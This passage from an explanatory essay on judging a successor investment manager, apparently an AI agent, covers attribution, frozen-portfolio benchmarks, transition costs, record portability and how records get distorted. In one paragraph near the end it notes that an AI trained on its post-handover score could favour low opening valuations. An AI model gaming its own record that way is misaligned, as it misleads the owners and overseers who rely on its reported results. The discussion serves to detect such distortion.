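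Smaller errors in choosing the index also distort the comparison. If 1 point of the index's 4% return came from dividends and the evaluator used a version of the index that leaves them out, the agent's lead would double from 1 point to 2. The draft guide recommends against price-only indices for this reason.

CFA Institute teaches trainee analysts that a misspecified benchmark invalidates both the attribution and any judgement of skill based on it. Its tests of a valid benchmark include whether someone could invest in it, whether it suits the manager's style, and whether the parties specified it in advance. The last test is harder to meet after a handover, because an owner who changes the manager may well change the strategy and the benchmark too. The draft guide lets firms join two benchmarks end to end, provided they disclose which one applied when. Where no suitable benchmark exists, it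 suggests instead reporting return contribution, which breaks the return down by holding. This avoids a false benchmark but gives the reader nothing to compare the return with.

### What each kind of data shows of a handover

Evaluators often don't know every holding and every trade, although we have assumed so far that they do. Analysts distinguish three types of attribution by the data they use.

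Returns-based attribution needs only the portfolio's total returns. A regression estimates how those returns moved with the market and with common styles, so the method can work even for a fund that keeps its holdings secret. It costs little to run but is less accurate than the alternatives, particularly for a portfolio with few holdings. It also shows very little about a handover. Nobody can tell from a year's return of 5% that the agent sold half of A. Even in a long series of returns, a new manager would show up only as a gradual change in how the fund behaves, which drifting prices could also cause.

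Holdings-based attribution uses the list of holdings at the start of a period and ignores any trades made during it. At a handover, the result therefore depends on when the list was taken. If it dates from just before the swap, the calculated return is 8%, the real return is 5%, and the report shows an unexplained residual of −3 percentage points, which is the agent's entire contribution against the frozen portfolio. If it dates from just after the swap, the calculated return is 5%, there is no residual, and the report doesn't show the effect of the trade.

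How firms treat residuals therefore matters here. Some report them separately, and some label them a trading effect, which would be accurate in this case. Others use an algorithm to spread the residual over the remaining effects so that the report adds up, but then the owner can't see the number they needed. CFA Institute asked firms to disclose which effect had absorbed a residual. It also cautioned that residuals have many causes besides trading, including data errors and different closing prices, so the successor didn't necessarily cause a given residual. Spaulding found in 2018 that the residuals in holdings-based reports can be large and don't necessarily correlate with the amount of trading.

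Transaction-based attribution uses the holdings and every trade, at the actual trade prices. It is the most accurate of the three methods and the most laborious, and it should reproduce the real return with no residual. For the agent, it would show the sale of 30 of A and the purchase of 30 of C. Trading costs usually end up in the selection effect, so a successor that spends money reorganising an inherited portfolio will look bad at picking shares for a while.

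Even a full list of trades doesn't show who ordered each one, which matters if the broker spent the new manager's first week carrying out instructions the predecessor had left. The list also omits decisions not to trade, so if the agent decided to keep B, there is no entry for that decision.

### The manager's return and the investor's money

Owners also add and withdraw money, and this can make a manager look better or worse for reasons beyond its control. The industry's answer is the time-weighted return. The evaluator calculates a return for each interval between deposits or withdrawals and compounds them:

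$$1 + R = (1+R_1)(1+R_2)\cdots(1+R_T)$$

A time-weighted return counts a good month the same whether the fund held a thousand dollars or a billion. This makes it suitable for judging the manager's skill if the manager has no influence over when money arrives. But it can describe poorly what happened to any investor's savings. Bagot and Armitage (2002) show this in *What has the manager done for me?*, using a fund with two investors.

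X puts $900 into a fund at the start. Y puts in $100 at the start and another $200 halfway through, which the manager keeps in cash. The fund gains 4.48% in the first interval and loses 2.15% in the second, while its benchmark gains 4.15% and loses 1.95%. Over both intervals, the time-weighted return, which is the usual measure, is 2.23% for the fund and 2.12% for the benchmark. By that measure, the manager did slightly better than the benchmark, and equally well for X and Y.

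The manager's effect in dollars differs between the two investors. X ends with $920.04, against $919.08 if the same money had gone into the benchmark, so the manager added $0.96. Y ends with $297.92, against $298.22 in the benchmark, so the manager cost Y $0.30. Y also ends with less than the $300 paid in, despite a reported return of 2.23%. The manager was ahead of the benchmark while Y had $100 in the fund and behind it when Y had about $304.

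X's small gain is also odd, because X did nothing and the gain came from how the manager handled Y's money. The shares and bonds did badly in the second interval, but the manager held Y's deposit in cash, which diluted the losses for everyone in the fund. Without that deposit, X would have ended about $5.17 behind the benchmark.

Bagot and Armitage propose measuring value directly. The evaluator starts an imaginary benchmark account with the same sum, adds or removes the same cash on the same dates, and compares the final balances. This is the contribution formula with the benchmark as the reference policy. The method suits an owner's question well, but it gives more weight to periods when the fund was large, so Bagot and Armitage doubt that it always suits comparisons of skill between funds. Time-weighting has a different weakness if the successor can influence when the owner adds money.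 An agent that persuades the owner to make a large deposit just before a bad quarter increases the owner's loss, but a time-weighted return leaves out the effect of that timing.

Suppose a new manager had taken over the fund at the halfway point, when it was $3.25 ahead of its benchmark. The fund finished the whole period $0.66 ahead, so simple subtraction gives the newcomer a shortfall of $2.59. A fair comparison starts the benchmark account with the $1,244.75 that the newcomer actually received, which makes the shortfall about $2.53. The other 6 cents come from the predecessor's lead shrinking in a falling market. Bagot and Armitage mention this kind of reset and note that the results for the separate periods then no longer add up to the result for the whole. That drawback seems acceptable when judging a successor.

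### What became of the draft guide

CFA Institute took comments on its draft from 14 October to 12 December 2025. The draft's recommendations were mostly about disclosure, such as stating the type of data used, labelling effects clearly and keeping to consistent time periods. It also recommended that firms present only effects that reflect their investment strategy. For instance, a report should include currency effects only if the manager makes currency decisions.

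The investment firm Capital Group (2025) objected that this was too specific. It picks investments share by share, so one could argue that an allocation effect arising from its process doesn't reflect its strategy.

The final version has been published. CFA Institute's *Work in Process* page lists its release as October 2026, but the publication is dated 23 November. Its title no longer includes the words "best practices". CFA Institute describes the publication as educational and advisory, separate from its Global Investment Performance Standards, and says that it leaves room for professional judgement and prescribes no single method of attribution. It deals mainly with marketing material, though firms can also use it for internal reports.

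The final guide keeps the principle that attribution should reflect how the investment decisions were made. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out crediting a successor agent with the +2.0 for allocation, since the agent made no decision about sectors. The owner may still want to see that figure, attributed to the predecessor.

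## Can the inherited portfolio serve as the benchmark?

The owner of the example fund could avoid arguing about indices by using the portfolio the agent took over as the benchmark. Finance researchers have done something close to this since the late 1970s, mostly with managers who stayed in their jobs. They compare a manager's present holdings with their older ones and see which do better afterwards. A manager who knows something about future returns should be moving money from shares that later do badly into shares that later do well.

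### Scoring a manager against its own past

Grinblatt and Titman (1993), in *Performance Measurement without Benchmarks*, introduced what researchers now call the portfolio change measure. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the weight of share $i$ in the portfolio at time $t$, and $r_{i,t+1}$ its return over the next period. The evaluator looks back $\tau$ periods for the earlier weights and averages over $T$ periods:

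$$\text{portfolio change measure} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i (w_{i,t} - w_{i,t-\tau})\, r_{i,t+1}$$

The weights add up to 1 on both dates, so their changes add up to zero, and an equal rise in every share has no effect on the score. The method suits cases where nobody knows the right benchmark, as the textbook chapter *Portfolio-Holdings Based Performance Evaluation* points out.

In the portfolio example, the handover weights serve as the earlier weights. A's weight fell from 0.60 to 0.30, B's stayed at 0.40 and C's rose from 0 to 0.30. The score for the year is −0.30 × 20% + 0.30 × 10%, or −3%, which matches the gap between the agent's 105 and the frozen portfolio's 108.

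The formula becomes misleading in the second year because it still uses the original weights. It therefore compares the manager with someone who keeps rebalancing to those weights, but price changes alone take the frozen portfolio from 60% in A to 66.7% by the end of the first year. If A then beat B by 10 points, a manager who had done nothing would score +0.67%.

Ferson and Khang (2002), in *Conditional Performance Measurement Using Portfolio Weights*, fix this by carrying the old portfolio forward by buy-and-hold, so its weights move with prices and a manager who never trades scores exactly zero. They also change what counts as a good return. Their conditional weight measure is

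$$\text{CWM}_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (w_{i,t} - w^{b}_{i,t})\big(r_{i,t+1} - \mathbb{E}[r_{i,t+1}\mid Z_t]\big)\,\Big|\, Z_t\Big]$$

where $w^{b}$ stands for the old weights carried forward and $Z_t$ for public information, such as interest rates, the market's dividend yield and a share's own recent return. A regression on $Z_t$ gives the return that an informed outsider would have expected from each share, and only the unexpected part counts.

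Suppose public data at the handover had pointed to a 5% return for A and 9% for C. Anyone reading the data could have made the agent's swap, which had an expected gain of 0.30 × (9 − 5), or 1.2 points. The simple measure includes that 1.2 in its −3. The conditional version uses returns relative to these forecasts. A beat its forecast by 15 points and C by 1, so the score is 0.30 × (1 − 15), or −4.2. More generally, if a manager has only public information, $Z_t$ already contains everything behind its trades. Unexpected returns average zero for any value of $Z_t$, so the score does too.

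Grinblatt and Titman had seen the need for something like this. They listed four ways, as Ferson and Khang recount, that a manager without special insight could use public information to score well on the simple measure: buying shares whose risk and expected return have temporarily risen, such as takeover targets; exploiting patterns in past returns; exploiting some shares' tendency to do well in January; and gradually changing the portfolio's risk.

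An owner might still be willing to pay for the 1.2. Ferson and Khang suggest comparing the public-information part with the owner's cost of monitoring the same data. If the owner would never have read the data, that part of the agent's work has some value even though it took no special insight.

### What researchers found in real funds

Grinblatt and Titman concluded that mutual fund managers' choices earned significantly positive risk-adjusted returns in 1976–85, especially in aggressive growth funds. Two years later, Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers (1995), in *Momentum Investment Strategies, Portfolio Performance, and Herding*, used the measure on 155 funds from the same data. The average score was 2.04% a year, with aggressive growth funds at 3.40% and balanced funds, which also hold bonds, at about zero.

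It is less clear that this was skill. The 119 funds that tended to buy recent winners averaged 2.6% a year, while the other 36 averaged about 0.1%, and anyone can buy what has just gone up. Ferson and Khang found something similar in 60 American pension portfolios from 1985 to 1994. The usual measures based on returns suggested that the managers had done well, but the conditional weight measure showed roughly neutral performance. Growth managers, who also tended to buy recent winners, had a small positive score on the simple version of the measure, but it disappeared once the effect of public information was removed. These were different funds in a mostly different decade, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but private information looks like a weaker explanation than buying recent winners.

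Ferson and Wang (2020), in *A Panel Regression Approach to Holdings-based Fund Performance Measures*, asked what such measures pick up. Their sample had 3,596 American equity funds from 1984 to 2012. When the evaluator first subtracts a suitable benchmark return from each share's return, the fund's expected score splits in two:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(w_{i,t},\, r_{i,t+1})}_{\text{predictive ability}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\alpha_i}_{\text{average holdings}}$$

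Here $r$ is the return after that subtraction and $\bar{w}_i$ is the fund's average weight in share $i$. Alpha, $\alpha_i$, is the share's average return after removing the part explained by exposure to the market or to a common style such as growth or momentum. A fund has predictive ability if it tends to hold more of a share than usual just before the share does better than usual. It scores well on average holdings if, over the long run, it has a lot of its money in high-alpha shares.

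The portfolio change measure mostly captures predictive ability, which accounted for 6.48 of the 7.69 points a year between the scores of the top and bottom fifths of funds. Another popular measure compares each share with others of similar size, price-to-book ratio and past return. On that measure, the gap was 6.61 points, of which 5.21 came from average holdings.

More than two thirds of that 5.21 came from what Ferson and Wang call buy-and-hold drift. An untouched portfolio drifts towards the shares that rise. Those shares also tend to have high measured alphas over the same period, so by the end the portfolio appears to favour high-alpha shares, though nobody chose this. Even index funds scored more than 1% a year on average holdings, and nearly all of it was drift. After Ferson and Wang removed the drift, the rest of the average-holdings part was negative for the median fund on every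 measure where they made the split.

An agent that inherits a good list of shares and leaves it alone can be mistaken for a talented long-term investor. The frozen portfolio drifts in the same way, so subtracting its return from the agent's removes this effect.

### Fixing the comparison at the handover

An evaluator can't apply the portfolio change measure unchanged when a new manager takes over. Grinblatt and Titman compared holdings with those of four quarters earlier. On the day the agent took over, the holdings of a year earlier were the predecessor's, and the predecessor may have traded since. Suppose those earlier holdings were 40% in A and 60% in B. The agent's changes would then appear to be −0.10 in A, −0.20 in B and +0.30 in C, and its score would be −2 + 2 + 3, or +3%. The agent would get credit for its predecessor's decision to move out of B, and so would score well for the year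 even though its own trade was bad.

The remedy is to fix the earlier weights at the handover date and carry them forward from there. For each period after the handover, the successor's score is

$$c_{t+1} = \sum_i (w_{i,t} - w^{F}_{i,t})\, r_{i,t+1}$$

where $w^{F}$ stands for the weights in the frozen portfolio. In the first year this gives the same −3% as before.

When there are many trades, the formula gives a score for every month and every share, so the owner can see whether a loss came from one very bad purchase or a series of small mistakes. The formula also needs no index. Ferson and Khang note that a benchmark built from a manager's own earlier holdings should be less vulnerable to long swings between investment styles. If growth shares have a very good year, a successor that inherited a growth portfolio gets no credit for that rise.

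The frozen portfolio needs a few rules, because companies pay dividends, merge and disappear. In their buy-and-hold portfolios, Ferson and Wang reinvested dividends in the shares that paid them and divided the proceeds of a delisted share among the rest. Somebody should write such rules down on the first day of a handover, including one for when the owner adds or withdraws money.

The comparison also assumes that, without skill, the successor's portfolio and the frozen one would earn the same on average, which won't be true if one is riskier. Telling skill from luck also takes time. Ferson and Khang used only portfolios with at least 20 quarters of holdings, while a successor finishing its first year has four.

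If the owner has no record of the agent's trades, they can still use a related measure, the return gap. *Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds* (Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng, 2008) defines it as a fund's reported return minus the return on the holdings it last disclosed. If the agent's fund last disclosed its holdings just before the swap, the gap is the same −3 points that a holdings-based attribution would have left as a residual. The paper also found that unobserved actions persistently created value in some funds and destroyed it in others, and that the gap predicted later performance.

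But like any residual, the gap can have causes besides the manager's decisions. Ferson and Khang's pension data include a similar gap between reported returns and those calculated from holdings at the start of each quarter. It averaged only 0.07% a quarter, but ranged from −0.73% to +0.68% across portfolios. Trades within the quarter could explain some of that, as could trading costs, unidentified securities, and approximate figures for bonds.

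### Keeping a share is also a decision

Because the agent never traded B, its score excludes the loss on B. That leniency is reasonable in the first week but hard to defend after a year.

An evaluator can respond by scoring the kept shares separately against the index, which gained 4%. The 30 left in A beat the index by 16 points, adding 4.8, and the 40 in B trailed it by 14 points, losing 5.6. Relative to the index, the kept shares therefore lost 0.8 and the agent's purchase of C gained 1.8, for a total lead of 1.

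This comparison now counts B, but it brings back the difficulty of choosing an index, and it credits the agent with 4.8 for keeping half of its predecessor's best pick. The agent may deserve some of that credit, since it could have sold all of A, but the holdings don't show whether it considered A or merely left it there. I would report this figure beside the −3 and not add the two together, because they use different reference policies.

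### How long should the frozen portfolio last?

Suppose that in the second year A was flat, B gained 20%, C gained 10%, and the agent made no further trades. The agent's portfolio grew from 105 to 115.5, while the frozen portfolio would have grown from 108 to 115.2. The swap had left the agent 3 behind the frozen portfolio after one year, but 0.3 ahead after two.

The frozen portfolio also becomes a less realistic benchmark over time. Ferson and Wang found that the correlation between a share's weight in a fund and its weight a quarter earlier averaged 0.83, and fell to 0.51 over four quarters. Since managers change their portfolios this much within a year, after two or three years the frozen one may not resemble anything the predecessor, or anyone else, would have held. It can also become concentrated in a few holdings. Ferson and Wang had to adjust their buy-and-hold portfolios to keep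 each holding below 5%, and a real fund may have its own limits that an untouched portfolio would eventually break.

Periodically resetting the benchmark to the agent's current holdings keeps the comparison recent, but it leaves out the later results of earlier decisions. With a reset after the first year, the agent scores −3% for that year and zero for the second, because it made no trades in the second year. Its record omits the second-year recovery, although the owner has the money. Resetting also makes the problem of kept shares worse, since C, which the agent chose, becomes part of the benchmark.

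The best interval seems to depend on how quickly a manager's bets pay off. Grinblatt and colleagues found relatively little performance when they looked back one quarter instead of four, which suggests that the funds' purchases paid off over about a year. A quarterly reset would have hidden most of the effect. Ferson and Khang tested their measure on simulated managers who knew something about the coming month's returns, and it detected that knowledge best with a lag of one quarter. A short lag suited those managers because their information was about the near future, while real fund managers seem to have made bets that took longer to pay off.

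The reset interval should therefore match how the successor invests, and the owner should fix it before seeing any results. A monthly reset might lose little for an agent that trades every day, but a year seems a more sensible minimum for one that buys and holds. An owner could also run two frozen portfolios, one from the handover and one reset each year, though the two comparisons would sometimes give results with different signs.

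### Risk, unseen trades and costs

A successor can beat the frozen portfolio in a rising market just by taking more risk. Grinblatt and Titman had evidence that their funds' old and new portfolios were equally sensitive to the market, but they were comparing each fund with its own recent past. A new manager may immediately adopt a different style from the predecessor's.

The evaluator can adjust for the change in risk. Suppose A moves one for one with the market, C moves twice as much, and a riskless account paid 1%, 3 points less than the index. The swap raised the portfolio's $\beta$ by 0.3, so the extra risk alone should have earned 0.9 points, and the agent's shortfall grows from 3 points to 3.9. This adjustment needs a market index and an estimate of $\beta$ for each share, so the method loses much of its simplicity. The conditional measure instead subtracts the reward for risk predicted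 from public data, but it needs a forecast for every share, and Ferson and Khang acknowledge that such forecasts are noisy.

Trades between snapshots cause a different problem. If the evaluator sees the holdings only once a quarter, an agent could sell A on Monday and buy it back on Friday, and the weights wouldn't show it. The account's actual return includes the effect of those trades, but using it can also give the agent credit for trading on public information. Ferson and Khang built 100 artificial portfolios that traded every month on public data alone. Their quarterly returns, adjusted for market risk, appeared to beat the market by an average of 1.03% a quarter. The conditional weight measure gave them −0.03%. An evaluator with a full list of trades could avoid both problems by updating the forecasts at each trade, but that would be a lot of work if the agent trades hourly.

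Finally, multiplying weights by returns leaves out trading costs. If the agent had paid 0.5 in commission at the end of the year, its account would have held 104.5, but the formula would still have given −3%. Comparing the account's actual value with the frozen portfolio's gives −3.5. That is closer to what the owner experienced, but it attributes the whole cost of the changeover to the successor, while the frozen portfolio has no trading costs. The 2.04% a year that Grinblatt and colleagues measured is also before costs, so the funds' investors may have received much less of it.

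## When does the new record start, and how can a handover distort it?

An owner who changes managers pays for the changeover, no matter whose record includes the cost. In the last example, the 0.5 commission came out of the account, and the start date of the new record determines whether it counts against the successor, the predecessor or neither.

### Who carries the cost of the changeover

*Transition Management* (Daigneau, Malone and Benham, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Meketa, recounts that investors used to tell a dismissed manager to sell everything and pass on the cash. This puts the selling costs in the old manager's last days and the buying costs in the new manager's first days, and the fund misses any market rise in between. A dismissed manager also has little reason to get good prices, so some owners halt the old manager's trading a few days before the change.

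Large pension funds often hire a transition manager instead, a specialist firm that turns the old portfolio into the new one and then leaves. Its trading costs count in neither manager's record. The remaining option is for the successor to take the shares as they are and do its own trading, as the agent did with A and C. Daigneau and colleagues like the incentives in this arrangement, because a new manager will trade carefully if bad trades hurt its own results.

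That only works if the new record has already started. The same paper reports that benchmarking typically begins once the portfolio is close to its intended shape, and that a short "seasoning period" may be necessary first. Webster (2019), in *Top Ten Tips For Transition Management*, warns owners that new managers typically don't start counting costs until their model portfolio is in place. The delay is reasonable in that the first weeks' results come partly from clearing out somebody else's positions, but it also lets a manager trade badly during the seasoning period without hurting its record.

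### Implementation shortfall

Commissions are usually the smaller part of the cost. Prices also move while orders wait, and big orders push prices the wrong way. Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave a name to the measure that includes all of this. The evaluator imagines a paper portfolio that made every intended trade at once and for free, and subtracts the real one:

$$\text{implementation shortfall} = R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{actual}}$$

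Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, traces the idea back to 1981 and gives an example. From 1979 to 1991, the paper portfolio of Value Line, an investment newsletter, returned 26.2% a year. A real fund that made the same trades, slightly later to avoid trading ahead of subscribers, returned 16.1%. Leinweber also points out that nobody can observe the true cost of a trade, because that would require knowing what the price would have been without it, so the shortfall serves as a workable substitute.

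Daigneau and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a $500 million fund:

| Portfolio | Value at the end of the transition | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Old holdings, left alone | $505.75 million | 1.15% |
| Target, bought instantly and free | $505.00 million | 1.00% |
| Actual | $502.85 million | 0.57% |

The shortfall is 0.43 points, but the owner is 0.58 points behind the frozen portfolio. The other 0.15 comes from the choice of target, which did slightly worse than the old holdings over these few days. If the successor chose the target and a transition manager did the trading, the 0.15 belongs to the successor and the 0.43 to the transition manager.

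Russell Investments' *Transition Management* describes the shortfall differently, as the difference between the return on the legacy portfolio and the return on the new one. An owner comparing two reports should check which definition each one uses.

### Moving the clock

The T Standard, which dates from 2003, is the industry's convention for when to start measuring. It uses closing prices on the day before the transition begins. If the target changes partway through, the change also takes effect at the previous night's close, according to Russell Investments' *The T Standard*.

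To see why the start date matters, suppose the agent's swap had taken two days instead of happening at once. The handover is at Friday's close, when the portfolio is worth 100. The agent moves 15 from A into C at Monday's close and another 15 at Tuesday's close, then pays 0.1 in commission. C rises 2% on each of those two days. It had already risen 5% in the month since the owner decided to hire the agent and carry out its plan. The prices of A and B don't change throughout.

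| Clock starts | Clock stops | Paper portfolio | Real portfolio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the owner decided | Tuesday's close | 102.77 | 100.20 | 2.57 |
| Friday's close (T Standard) | Tuesday's close | 101.21 | 100.20 | 1.01 |
| Monday's close | Tuesday's close | 100.60 | 100.20 | 0.40 |
| Friday's close | Monday's close | 100.60 | 100.00 | 0.60 |

The trades are the same in every row. Starting one day late cuts the reported cost by more than half, and stopping one day early also makes it look smaller. (Had C been falling, a late start would have hidden a gain from waiting. A late start isn't always flattering, but a start date that somebody picks after seeing the prices probably will be.)

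The row that starts at Monday's close also makes the agent's first purchase appear free, because the agent bought those 15 of C at exactly the price from which the record starts. Russell Investments' *Don’t let the frame block the complete transition picture* describes transition managers who routinely trade at the price from which they are measured. It cites an estimate that buying $1 billion of international shares at the close costs almost 0.038% in price impact, none of which shows up if closing prices are also the reference. It also compares two plans for one large transition. Trading immediately had an expected cost of 0.30%, give or take 0.19 points. Waiting for the close had a lower expected cost of 0.26%, but the likely range was twice as wide, at 0.38 points either way. A record that starts at the first day's close leaves out most of that extra risk. Russell has an interest here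 because it sells transition services and helped to develop the T Standard, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Trading before the benchmark point can also distort results under the T Standard. Cusworth (2015), in *Transition management*, quotes a large British investor as saying that many clients ask for this. Starting early can be sensible for a client who wants to reduce risk quickly. But if the early purchases push up the price of C before Friday's close, the paper portfolio starts from the higher price and the reported shortfall shrinks. The head of the committee behind the industry's code of practice called the debate about implementation shortfall "endless" and cited it as one reason some firms hadn't signed the code.

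The owner's delay caused the 1.56-point loss between the first two rows. Nobody was trading during that month, so neither the agent nor a transition manager was responsible. Webster recommends "event shortfall", a measure that starts at the decision to change managers, partly to put pressure on the people responsible for such delays. State Street research that Webster cites found delays averaging between one and twelve months in 70% of American transitions in 2015.

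### Losses in nobody's record

A gap opens when the old record stops before the new one starts. Suppose that in the agent's year from the earlier example, which runs from 100 to 105, the portfolio dipped to 97 by the end of January. The predecessor's record ends at the handover, at 100. The agent's record begins after its seasoning period, at the end of January, so it shows a gain from 97 to 105, or 8.2%.

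The owner earned 5%. January's loss of 3 is in neither record, so the agent's 8.2% looks slightly better than the 8% that the frozen portfolio earned over the full year. The comparison is wrong because the agent's figure leaves out January. If the frozen portfolio was also worth 97 at the end of January, it gained 11.3% over the rest of the year.

An owner can close the gap by requiring each record to start where the previous one ends. If the transition needs its own period, it gets its own return, and the returns before, during and after the transition compound to the owner's return, like the intervals in a time-weighted return. For the agent's year, multiplying 0.97 for January by 1.082 for the remaining months gives 1.05. Someone then has to explain January's loss, although the calculation doesn't show who caused it.

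### Who may claim a past record

Managers also take their records with them when they move. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which investment firms adopt voluntarily, call this portability. Under the current text, CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards for Firms* (2019, also known as the 2020 edition), a new firm may join an old firm's record to its own only if substantially all the people who made the investment decisions now work for it and their decision-making process remains substantially intact and independent. The new firm must also hold records that support the figures, and there must be no break between the two periods. If there is a break but the other conditions hold, the firm may still show the old record separately.

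Under a binding US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, explained in the Federal Register's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), an investment adviser may advertise results from another firm only if the people "primarily responsible" for them now manage accounts at the adviser. If a committee made the decisions, substantially the same committee must be in charge now. The old accounts must be similar enough to the new ones to be informative. The adviser must include every account that those people managed in a substantially similar way, except that it may omit an account if doing so would neither materially raise the result nor alter the required time periods. It must also disclose prominently that the results come from another firm.

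Both sets of rules depend on who made the decisions, which can be hard to determine. CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* describes a manager who makes every decision for a group of emerging-market portfolios and then joins another firm, without the research department and trading desk that supported the work, and considers whether the record moves too. The binding answer is that the new firm must determine whether this one manager counts as "substantially all" of the decision makers.

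Neither system appears to have any rule or guidance on a manager that is an AI model, or on what happens to a record when somebody replaces the model. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), which contains its staff's answers about the rule, covers fees, testimonials and similar matters. Robinson's *GIPS Standards & Regulatory Update* (2026) lists CFA Institute's current and possible projects as of March, and none is about AI managers. In August CFA Institute (2026) did announce a conference session on AI and performance measurement.

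It is unclear how the existing rules apply to AI models. A model that moves to another firm without its instructions, data and tools is much like the manager who moved without the research department. But the SEC's wording refers to persons, so the relevant decision makers might be the staff who set the model up and can overrule it. On that reading, a firm that kept the staff and replaced the model could keep advertising the record.

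More commonly, a firm probably replaces the model behind its own fund, much as Anthropic twice replaced the model behind its shopkeeper Claudius. The portability rules don't apply, because nothing has moved between firms. CFA Institute also forbids firms from using changes in their organisation as a reason to alter past performance. The fund therefore keeps one continuous record, whose first years may come from a model no longer in use. The firm might have to disclose the change under the GIPS requirement to disclose significant events. A cautious firm could also treat the replacement like a break between firms and show the results before and after it separately.

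### Writing down the inheritance

So far every holding has had a market price, but many inherited positions include things that don't, such as warehouse stock, a private company or an unpaid invoice. Somebody has to estimate their opening value. If the successor does it, it can make its first-year results look better by estimating low.

A successor takes over a shop with 50 in cash and stock that the predecessor's books value at 50. Over the year the successor sells all the stock for 50 and otherwise breaks even, so the shop ends with 100 in cash and no gain. But if the successor writes the stock down to 30 on the first day, the opening value falls to 80, and the successor records a gain of 25% for the same year. The write-down of 20 goes into the predecessor's final accounts, or into a one-off item that readers tend to skip.

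An honest write-down can produce the same accounts. Perhaps the stock really was worth 30 and the successor found unusually good buyers. A reader can't tell from the books alone whether the successor was a skilled seller or the opening estimate was too low.

Accountants call a large write-off of this kind a "big bath". *Earnings Management and Nonroutine Executive Changes* (Pourciau, 1993) studied 73 companies where the chief executive changed outside normal succession. In the year of the change, the new executives took large write-offs and made accounting choices that lowered reported earnings. Their choices the next year raised earnings. The departing executives' choices lowered earnings in their last year, although Pourciau had expected them to inflate earnings.

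That last result suggests that an early write-off isn't always a trick. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes in accounting and spending around a chief executive's departure. Managers seemed to use their discretion only at companies that had already been doing badly. A company in trouble is more likely both to lose its chief executive and to own assets worth less than its books show.

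If an AI successor is scored on the change since the handover and also sets the opening values, low estimates of those values raise its score. Training that rewards the score could therefore favour low estimates, even if the AI doesn't intend to distort the record.

### Smoothed prices

A predecessor can distort the handover too, by reporting losses late. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, describe a fund's reported return as a weighted average of its recent true returns:

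$$R^{\text{reported}}_t = \theta_0 R_t + \theta_1 R_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_k R_{t-k}, \qquad \theta_0 + \theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k = 1$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the current month, 0.3 for the month before and 0.2 for the month before that. If the assets lose 10% in the predecessor's final month, the predecessor reports a loss of 5%. The successor then reports losses of 3% and 2% in its first two months, even if the assets don't move again. Smoothing delays gains in the same way, so if the predecessor leaves after a very good month, the successor gets some of the credit.

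Over a long period, smoothing doesn't change the average return, but it makes the fund look safer. If true returns are independent from month to month, these weights reduce the reported volatility to about 62% of its true value. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by volatility, is then about 1.6 times its true value.

An evaluator can detect smoothing because it makes each reported return resemble the one before it. With a long enough record, the evaluator can estimate the smoothing weights and move late losses back to the months they came from. But the resemblance doesn't prove bad faith. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov emphasise that assets which rarely trade have no fresh prices, so an honest manager who relies on old quotes or appraisals will also produce smooth returns.

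### Selling insurance against rare disasters

Some risks taken before a handover cause losses only after it. Suppose a predecessor with 100 in a riskless account that pays no interest sells insurance against a market crash. It collects 2 a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that it must pay out 40. The expected payout is also 2 a year, so the strategy earns nothing on average. But there is about an 81% chance of four years without a crash, in which case the predecessor leaves with a record of steady 2% annual returns and no visible risk. If the contracts are still running, the loss from a later crash will appear in the successor's record.

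Ordinary measures handle this badly, the Sharpe ratio especially, because a quiet record has little or no volatility. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that a manager without special information couldn't expect to raise by such means, or by changing the level of risk partway through in response to earlier results. For annual returns $r_t$, a riskless rate $r_{f,t}$ and $T$ years, their measure is

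$$\hat{\Theta} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how heavily large losses count. The result can be read as an annual return above the risk-free rate, after a deduction for risk.

Suppose the fund starts each year with 100 and, over twenty years, gains 2% in nineteen of them and loses 38% in the one crash year. The average return is zero. With $\rho$ at 3, the measure gives about −2.1% a year, so the insurance seller scores worse than someone who left the money in the account.

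For the four quiet years alone, though, the same measure gives +2.0%. "Manipulation-proof" refers to the manager's expected score across all possible outcomes, and a record without a crash contains nothing to penalise. A predecessor who leaves before a crash therefore keeps the good score. An evaluator has to examine the contracts themselves to detect the risk.

Comparing the successor with the frozen portfolio helps here. If the crash comes in the successor's first year, the frozen portfolio also loses 40 on the inherited contracts, so the loss cancels. If the successor were compared with an index, the full loss would count against it. The frozen-portfolio comparison is too generous if the successor ignored a cheap way to end the contracts. It also requires a complete list of what the successor inherited, because if the frozen portfolio contained only the shares, the whole loss would count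 against the successor.

### Valuing and tracking what the successor inherits

The obvious safeguard is to have an independent valuer assess the inherited position on the day of the handover, before either manager's results depend on the valuation. In the shop, valuing the stock at 50 would remove the 25% gain. For the insurance contracts, the valuer could record the expected payouts as a debt, which would eliminate the predecessor's profit before the successor takes over.

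But a valuation is an estimate. Suppose the valuer can only place the stock somewhere between 45 and 55. The shop's opening value is between 95 and 105, so a closing value of 100 could be anything from a 5.3% gain to a 4.8% loss. That range is wide enough to hide most of the effect a good or bad manager has in a year. The valuer may also depend on the predecessor's records, and can't price a lawsuit nobody has mentioned or, in software, a defect nobody has found.

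The other safeguard is for the owner to list each inherited item at its handover value and follow it until somebody sells it, pays it or lets it expire. Any difference from the handover value goes on a separate line. If the successor had written the stock down to 30 and then sold it for 50, the gain of 20 would appear under inherited stock and the rest of the shop would show zero. Readers could see that the whole gain depended on the opening estimate. This method is also better for items that nobody can value well at the start.

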